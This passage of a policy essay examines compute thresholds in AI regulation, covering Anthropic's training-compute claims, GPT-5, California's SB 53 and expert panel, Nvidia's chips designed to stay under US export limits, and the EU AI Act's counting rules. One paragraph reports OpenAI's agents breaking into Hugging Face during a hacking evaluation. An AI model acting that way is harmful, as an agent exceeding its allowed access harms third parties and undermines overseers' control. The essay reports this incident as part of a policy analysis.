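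Nesov's revision shows how easily an outsider can be wrong. He now guesses that Anthropic used half as many chips as he had thought, and that they did arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which most current chips process about half as fast as 8-bit numbers. Each change halves his estimate of the total operations. A regulator who multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training would face the same problem. By Nesov's figures, the gap between the two formats is about 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, so the regulator could not get a useful estimate from the chip count without knowing the format.

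No outsider has confirmed McCandlish's claim. The research organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A month later he published a compute claim himself, and conceded that it would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

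One reason to give the claim more weight than an ordinary company post is that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so a senior figure there who misleads investors about something material risks a lawsuit. But that risk mostly deters plain falsehoods, and the claim is hard to prove false because it gives no model names or totals.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Anthropic isn't the first leading developer to train a flagship model with less compute than outsiders expected. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that this was unusual because each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations.

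Part of Epoch's explanation is a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst there, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025. He estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI also needed those chips to answer users' questions and run experiments, and he thought using half of them on one run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

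The chip shortage explains why GPT-5 was not trained with 10^27 operations, but it wouldn't keep a run below 10^26. A run of 10^26 needs about 20,000 chips for the same length of time, or 4 per cent of what OpenAI had.

OpenAI had also found ways to get more performance from the same compute, mainly through reinforcement learning on existing models. Figures that the companies released in late 2026 support this. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan compared those losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests.

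| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable after heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to use its next chips for reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that the published curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate but doesn't prove it, because better algorithms also lower the loss.

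California's SB 53 is very unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI might have anticipated the law, but a company with billions in revenue and increasingly large models could not have expected to remain exempt for long. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to go back to using more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

The model of holding back can describe what happened. For a firm short of chips, the price of an operation, p, is what those chips would earn elsewhere, in serving customers or running experiments. If p doubles, the preferred size of a training run, a/p, halves. A developer that would have trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations now prefers 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and would do so even if no law existed.

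### How an outsider could tell restraint from efficiency

Anthropic seems to have little motive to keep models below 10^26 operations to avoid regulation. One model above that threshold is enough to bring a company with its revenue under California's full duties, and the word "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. Keeping its other models below the threshold would only spare it a transparency report for each, and it already publishes system cards.

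Since June 2026, Anthropic has also proposed that rules for large developers should start at 10^25 operations, and McCandlish used his disclosure to argue that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. A company that kept its training runs small to escape the law would undermine that strategy by asking for a lower threshold. McCandlish also said that many of the runs were considerably smaller than 10^26, and a firm that only wants to avoid a threshold has no reason to stop far below it.

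All of this evidence is indirect, and the best direct evidence would be the company's internal planning documents. Before a large run, developers use small experiments to forecast how good a model will be at each size, then decide how many chips to give it. A plan that forecast the best result at 1.4 × 10^26 operations, followed by a decision to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 with no technical reason, would nearly prove avoidance. A memo moving chips to reinforcement learning because the company expected larger gains there would suggest efficiency instead.

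Few outsiders could see such documents, though California's attorney general could demand them in a lawsuit and employees could reveal them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that the company will embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and it lists compute allocation as one of three things to measure publicly. These evaluators could check McCandlish's claim in an afternoon if Anthropic let them see the training logs. It is less certain that they could publish the answer, given what METR had to leave out.

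Training totals just below 10^26 operations would also be informative. An investigator who knew one company's exact totals would not need the many models that a bunching test requires. One run of 9.8 × 10^25 would prove little, since engineers like round targets, but several generations in a row between 9 and 10 × 10^25, while the company's stock of chips doubled each year, would be hard to explain without the law. The totals would have to include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A company carefully avoiding the threshold would finish pretraining at perhaps 7 × 10^25 to leave room for reinforcement learning, so estimates of pretraining alone would look normal.

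The trained model may also offer evidence of avoidance. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. If a developer stopped a run early to stay under a threshold, the model would have been trained on too little text for its size. But this would only reveal a late decision, because a developer that planned from the start to avoid the threshold would have built a smaller model.

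Lowering the threshold would give the cleanest test of whether a developer stopped there for efficiency or avoidance. Suppose a developer wanted a run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 10^26 to avoid the rules, and legislators then lowered the threshold to 10^25. Cutting the run to 10^25 would ruin the model, so the developer would accept the duties and no longer have a reason to stay at 10^26. Its next run would be 40 per cent larger. A developer that had stopped at 10^26 for efficiency would not change the size of its runs. Lower thresholds should therefore produce larger runs from the firms that had been avoiding the old one. Training compute has at times grown four- or fivefold in a year, so a 40 per cent increase would be visible only by comparison with developers that the law had covered all along.

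No public document shows that any AI developer has trained a smaller model because of a law. The nearest documented case of restraint is Anthropic's delay of a new base model, which no law required. In a stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, the company disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining the model for more than a month to protect its weights better against theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and added alignment work to the reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside saw the original date or will see the new run begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delayed model may also be larger rather than smaller, and Nesov guesses it will use about 1.5 ×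 10^27 operations.

### Ball's argument that compute is already a cost

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that developers would end up under compute thresholds without meaning to. Because compute is an expense, he reasons, any developer that can get the same result with less of it will do so, and a legal threshold adds one more reason. He contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act's asset thresholds, which distort what banks do. Companies generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small works against its own interest.

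A developer that keeps its revenue at 490 million dollars to stay under a revenue threshold also turns customers away, and its competitors take them. But if it learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, it saves money and may also escape the law. The banks that waited below 10 billion dollars eventually crossed that threshold, often by buying another bank, but a developer below 10^26 operations may never need to cross.

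Ball's examples support part of this. A year after GPT-4 came out, Cohere released a model that outperformed the original version with about one-eighteenth as many weights. OpenAI was also rumoured to have shrunk the versions of GPT-4 it served to customers by 80 to 90 per cent. But the laws don't measure the number of weights, and a small model can still take an enormous training run if the developer gives it enough text. Ball's better example is the Japanese company Sakana AI, which merged existing open models into one that beat each of them on benchmarks. The merger itself took very little compute.

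His main claim holds only for some firms, and the model shows which. Suppose better algorithms make each operation worth g old ones. The payoff becomes

a ln(gC) − pC = a ln g + a ln C − pC.

The new term, a ln g, doesn't depend on C, so the preferred run is still a/p. The firm trains with as much compute as before, and the whole efficiency gain goes into a better model. The firm would use less compute only if it wanted a fixed level of ability and would pay nothing for more, in which case it would need 1/g of the old compute.

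A company that sells a customer-service assistant may be close to the second case, while laboratories competing for the best model have behaved more like the first. Until 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew fast even though algorithms were improving quickly. McCandlish's statement suggests that this changed at Anthropic, at least for some models. Efficiency alone doesn't explain the change. Competing uses for the chips, as with GPT-5, are a better explanation.

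Efficiency does undermine the threshold in another way, because developers need less compute over time to reach the same ability. The figure of 10^26 dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every nine months, as estimated, then by December 2026, 37 months later, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 by using 10^26 / 2^(37/9), or about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below even the threshold Anthropic proposes.

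Ball thought legislators could keep raising the threshold to follow the largest firms, but would then miss smaller ones that reach the same ability a little later. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and cover much of the industry as chips became cheaper. He didn't expect the threshold to miss a leading laboratory's flagship models. He wanted to drop compute as a trigger for regulating models and rely instead on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better testing.

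### Compute as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, answers critics like Ball. It argues that a compute threshold is meant to select models worth testing, not to decide which are dangerous, and that restrictions should depend on the test results. Without a filter, it says, regulators would have to demand costly evaluations of every new model, which would crush start-ups even though most of the models tested would obviously pose no serious risk. Alternatives such as the number of users are available only after release, which it considers too late. It also argues that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to risk getting caught lying to the government about it.

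The point about cost is still strong, but a crude filter is acceptable only if it rarely misses its target. The article relied on the fact that the most capable language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws rested largely on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods. If frontier Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the assumption no longer holds at that threshold.

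Lowering the threshold would fix much of the problem. Covering a harmless model is a much smaller error than missing a dangerous one, because the first only requires the developer to file a short report, while the second may leave the model with no scrutiny at all. *Abandon compute thresholds* leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. It also suggests covering any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, an idea taken from drafts of SB 1047.

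Limits based on measures other than compute also have problems. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's figures above, a pretraining loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

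Kaplan's other objection, as 机器之心 reports it, is a stronger form of Ball's. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it winds down training, and then repair the damage with reinforcement learning at almost no commercial cost. A capability score is harder to keep low, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie. But a developer knows its compute in advance and can plan around it, whereas nobody knows a model's score until it has been trained and tested.

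### The California panel and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. According to IT之家, McCandlish cited the incident as one that escaped regulation because the rules relied only on the threshold of 10^26 operations. This is hard to check because he also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, and the report gives no compute total for the models involved. The threshold may also not be the only reason. California's definition of a reportable incident deals mostly with injury, catastrophic harm and the loss of control over frontier models, so a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside it whatever the model's size.

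By then, after a series of attacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom had asked a new group of four experts how to strengthen the state's law. The group published its recommendations on 18 November, sixteen days before McCandlish's statement. According to CalMatters, a California news organisation, it proposed independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The governor's announcement, as published by Random Lengths News, also lists a power to cap the use of AI to build better AI.

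Neither account mentions a new compute threshold. The proposals would give the state much stronger powers over the developers its law covers, so it would matter more which developers are covered. If legislators attach the new duties to the existing definitions, a developer whose models all stay under 10^26 operations would also escape the testing and the shutdown orders. Developers would then gain more by staying below the threshold, because an order to shut down a model costs a company far more than a transparency report.

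Some of the panel's recommendations would make avoidance easier to detect. The panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which could give regulators some of the figures they need to check a claimed training total. The panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know why a training run stopped when it did.

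### Who would bear a threshold of 10^25

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the lower threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal safety legislation. He said it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that it would therefore cover smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost and gain an advantage.

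Sacks's comparison looks weaker after McCandlish's statement four days later. If some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above 10^25. But Sacks is right about fixed costs. At the assumed price, a run of 10^25 operations costs 10 million dollars, a tenth of the cost at 10^26, while the paperwork costs the same. Suppose full compliance cost 10 million dollars for every developer above the line. Stopping at 10^25 would cost a firm 10 × (r ln r − r + 1) million dollars, where r is the size of the run it wanted divided by 10^25. That cost reaches 10 million when r is e, or about 2.7, so every developer that wanted a run of between 1 and 2.7 × 10^25 operations would cut it back to 10^25. At a line of 10^26, the same compliance cost would hold back only firms that wanted up to about 1.48 times the line.

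Anthropic's proposal largely avoids this because it applies the lower threshold only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would not be subject to it.

McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If Anthropic needs 5 × 10^25 operations for a model that takes a competitor 2 × 10^26, the present threshold covers only the competitor's model, while a threshold of 10^25 would cover both. His claim is plausible if Anthropic is compared with other large laboratories. The burden on Anthropic need not be heavy, though, because it already does most of what the laws require. A large company with no safety framework would have more to build.

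Both men have something to gain. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm whose start-ups could benefit from lighter rules. McCandlish co-founded Anthropic, which had been on the stock market for two weeks when he told the public, including investors, that it trains better models with less compute than its rivals. Rules that burden Anthropic only lightly could also slow less prepared competitors. These interests don't show who is right about the facts. Anthropic could settle most of that dispute by publishing the compute total of each Claude model, or by letting its embedded evaluators publish it.

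## Nvidia's chips for China: products designed to fit under an export threshold

Nvidia's sales to China are the best-documented case in AI policy of a company designing products to stay under a numerical limit. Outsiders cannot yet check how much compute went into a Claude model, but they can check a chip's performance because its maker publishes the figures and customers test them. The US government set a limit on chip exports in October 2022 and tightened it in 2023 and 2025. Nvidia designed new products to fit under the first two versions.

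### The rule of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technology requires an export licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that met two conditions, and the government would normally refuse to grant one.

The first condition was that a chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding traffic with its own memory. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to each other, and Fortune (2023) explains that chips with fast links are best suited to such networks.

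The second condition was processing power, measured as a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a maker from lowering its score by quoting a different number format.

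The bureau judged both link speed and processing performance by the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so an exporter could work out before designing a chip whether it would need a licence. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, was right at the limits, with links of 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of 4,992.

### The A800 and the H800

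The government had already told Nvidia in August 2022 to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence, and the company warned investors that this put 400 million dollars of quarterly sales at risk. By early November it had a replacement for the A100, called the A800. Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 October, production began at most about three weeks after the rule came out. The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed.

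| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Processing score | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia lowered the link speed and kept the processing power, except that it also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. The export rule covered only chips that met both its processing-power and link-speed conditions, so Nvidia could choose the reduction that hurt its customers less. Verdict, a business news site, reported at the time that the A800 complied by having less processing power, but the figures it gave were link speeds.

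How much the slower links on Nvidia's A800 and H800 delay training depends on how long chips wait for data from each other. Moving the same data takes 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, and 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100. If the original chips spend a tenth of each training step waiting for data, the step takes 5 per cent longer on the A800 and 12.5 per cent longer on the H800. If they spend three-tenths of it waiting, the step takes 15 per cent longer on the A800 and 37.5 per cent longer on the H800. A buyer could make up for most of this with more chips, or with software that sends less data. By late 2023, according to a history of these chips by Tom's Hardware, Chinese firms were training AI models on the H800 without significant problems.

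### What the October 2023 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security reached much the same conclusion in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which reports that some chips not covered by the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. The new rule kept the processing limit at 4,800 but dropped the link-speed condition, so a chip that reached the limit now needed a licence however slow its links were. (One reply to public comments in the same document still describes the condition as retained, but it does not appear in the new limits.) That change alone was enough to cover the A800 and the H800.

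The rule also gave processing power a more exact definition. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because data sheets count each step as two operations, so for most chips TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the number of bits.

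Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. The bureau added it because a buyer could otherwise get the same power from a larger number of small chips. If an A100 were cut into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would keep the original density of about 6.0 and would still need a licence, because the rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

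Below that level is a second tier, in which a seller may export to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections. Taking the two tiers together, a data-centre chip falls outside the rule only if it stays under these limits:

| TPP | Density must be below |
|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No limit |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 4,800 or more | Always covered |

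### The H20

Nvidia had new designs within weeks. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, published the specifications of three chips for China and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit it stays just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

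The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400. At 2,400, the chip would have needed a performance density under 1.6 to avoid the restriction, which means spreading that processing power over more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100.

Because the export rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored the H20's links to 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and more of it, 96 gigabytes against 80. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the China chips would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running a trained language model, a task in which memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

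For training, though, the second rule hurt Chinese buyers far more than the first. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, so matching one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, each using as much silicon as an H100. Nvidia designed its chips to fall just under the threshold both times. The 2022 threshold had little effect because buyers could manage without what Nvidia cut to meet it, but the 2023 threshold limited processing power, which training depends on. Products clustered just under a threshold are therefore weak evidence that it has failed, and a better test is how much of the restricted ability they still have.

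### Whether a chip that meets the rule is a workaround

An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it (Euronews, 2022). The second claim was relevant because the rule also covered chips that someone could reprogramme to reach the limit. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department first.

US officials saw the same chips differently. The 2023 rule describes the density limit as a way "to prevent technical workarounds". In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the result let China do AI, she would restrict the chip the next day.

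Nvidia's legal position is strong. A numerical limit allows sales below it, and the bureau chose numbers so that exporters could classify their own products. It could have forbidden any chip useful for training large models, but every exporter would then have had to guess which chips were covered. The bureau responded by rewriting the rule and did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the old one, which supports this reading.

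The argument against the A800 is that it undermined the purpose of the export rule. The government wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and Nvidia made the A800 only to supply customers the rule was meant to cut off. Making the chip was threshold gaming, but it was also lawful. The fault lay in the threshold, which only the Bureau of Industry and Security could fix.

### From a limit to case-by-case licences

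The H20 stayed outside the rule for about a year and a half. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and, according to its stock-market filing, for any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The 2023 rule had not limited either bandwidth, and Nvidia had kept both high.

The government let H20 sales resume that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's processing power and better memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the limit on processing performance, which is consistent with the 1,600 figure.

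According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule that followed in January 2026 had officials consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to American customers, and independent US laboratories had to test the chips. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, also owed a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States for this purpose. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the policy changes proposed around then could shrink the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 to 3.54.

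Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A shortage of approvals was not the main reason. Licensing data released by a House committee in November show that the bureau had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, although Alibaba got only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had asked for. Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

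According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

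Redesigning a chip helps a company much less under this system, because an official can refuse the chip whatever its specifications. The company has more to gain from persuading officials, and the decision to allow the H200 came after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The system is also slow; Nvidia said review and licensing had taken more than half a year.

### What the chip case shows about redesign and revision

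When a legal limit depends on one measured quantity, a company will look for a design that lowers that quantity and keeps the rest. This is easier when the limit applies only if two quantities both exceed a threshold, since lowering either is enough. California's full duties depend on both compute and revenue in this way, so a developer that finds it expensive to limit its compute can keep its revenue under the threshold instead, or the reverse. The 2023 chip rule closed most of the gap by making high processing power enough on its own to trigger the controls, with density as a further test for smaller chips.

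The bureau could respond because it can change the limits itself. Under a 2018 law it may impose controls without first publishing a proposal, and it did so in 2022 and 2023, asking for comments afterwards. It gave exporters about 30 days before most of the 2023 changes took effect, saying a longer delay would let Chinese buyers stockpile. It can also restrict a single product by writing to its maker, as it did with the H20. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new thresholds for the legislature to enact.

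Even so, the power to revise rules quickly shortens these gaps only if the regulator uses it, and the bureau was slower than Nvidia. The A800 was on sale for about a year before the rule covered it, and the H20 for longer. Another workaround, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in data centres outside China, lasted longer still. The 2023 rule noted the practice and asked for comments on rules for cloud providers, but an interim rule against such remote use came only on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

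Designing a product to stay under a threshold is harder to prove for an AI developer than for Nvidia. Nvidia sold the A800 in China, where the export rule applied, while selling the A100 in markets where it didn't, so anyone could see what the company made without the limit. A developer usually trains one flagship model for every market, so there is no second model to show how large it would have been without a threshold. Customers also can't measure a model's training compute by using it, whereas chip buyers can measure a chip's speed.

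## The EU's 10^25 threshold and how it counts modified and combined models

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, and it can bring an individual model under the rules even if the model falls below the threshold. American export officials had the same two powers, which let them respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips.

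That presumption does not depend on revenue, so several of the manoeuvres available in California do not work in the EU. Closing a merger in late April instead of early April makes no difference, and neither does buying a company's assets instead of its shares. The drawback is that a start-up with no income whose model exceeds the threshold owes the same duties as Google.

The duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a model (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the firm is based. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. These duties add to a lighter set, mostly documentation and copyright rules, that starts at about 10^23 operations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission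 has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a small firm that neglects its duties risks a much larger fine than it would under California's cap of 1 million dollars.

### Notification, rebuttal, designation and revision

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this strictly. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts, because they allocate chips to a large run in advance. If the estimate is under 10^25, they must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use. The guidelines don't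 bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The notification duty is meant to prevent concealment, the method French firms used when they declared 49 employees but had more. It also covers developers that cross the threshold gradually and claim not to have noticed. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The weakness is that the provider supplies the figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses ways to check them, including comparing two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

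A provider can include arguments in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk. This weakens the incentive to stay under the threshold, because a firm that wants to go slightly over it can contest the classification instead of shrinking its training run. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. Leading models now use around 10^26 operations or more, so a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 and scoring ordinarily on tests should have a good case. The right to contest therefore helps most when a firm is just over the threshold, which is also when it would have lost least by shrinking the run.

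A provider that contests the classification, however, bears the burden of proof and owes all the duties while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures make the model harmless, since the Commission treats those measures as part of complying. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify it again. A firm that fears a slow decision might still prefer a smaller training run that stays under the threshold.

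The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test scores and reach, so a firm's size can matter indirectly through how many people use its model. This power covers models that are unusually capable for their compute, such as a distilled model or one from an unusually efficient developer. It is much less useful against a firm that wanted to use 1.3 × 10^25 operations but stopped at 9.9 × 10^24, because its model would probably be well behind the leaders and the Commission would have no ground for designating it. The provider's duties begin when the Commission notifies it, and after six months the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

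The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under powers written into the law and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. This is the remedy for a threshold that gradually stops matching the technology, a problem that Ball and McCandlish both describe.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that a provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. It then gives examples on both sides.

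| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's later training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the provider discards | Yes |
| Training any weights that the provider combines or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
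| Experiments that only teach engineers something | No |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the provider needed them to find the ten. California's law doesn't clearly count such compute.

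The Commission exempts generated text that is public because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A provider could therefore publish the text it generated and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. Rivals could then train on that text, which is probably enough to deter most firms with valuable data.

Every operation counts equally regardless of how many bits it uses, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can't count each operation as half.

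Providers may estimate their total in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For common language models, they can instead multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text), and then by six. For example, a provider might use 2,300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's figure. If the chips ran at 50 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 8.8 × 10^24 operations. At 60 per cent it would be about 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

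The Commission asks providers for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 operations could meet that standard even if the true figure were just over 10^25. The act itself allows no margin, so a provider with exact logs has no excuse for a low estimate, but outsiders would find it hard to show that one was deliberate. Earnouts in American mergers created the same room for judgement.

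Splitting work between versions is also harder than in California, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the pre-training run as part of one model's life, not as the creation of new models. It is less clear how to count the compute when a model has two versions. Suppose a firm trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and then fine-tunes two versions with 2.5 × 10^24 each. Each version has used 8.5 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, but the model as a whole has used 1.1 × 10^25, which is over it. The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model favours the higher figure, but the rule of counting compute that contributed to a model's abilities favours the lower, since neither version gains anything from the other's fine-tuning.

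Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and that later deadline covers their whole life. A provider that keeps extending an old model therefore has more time than one that releases a new model.

### When an outsider becomes the provider

Firms often take a model that another company has released and train it further. The Commission doesn't want all of them to take on a provider's duties, only those whose modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a rule of thumb, it proposes that a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses one-third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

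The rule doesn't apply to the provider's own later work, all of which counts, or to a contractor acting for the provider. The Commission looks at who controls the weights, so a parent company would gain nothing by having a subsidiary do the extra training. Sharing one training run between two independent firms doesn't help either, because the group's coordinator is usually the provider.

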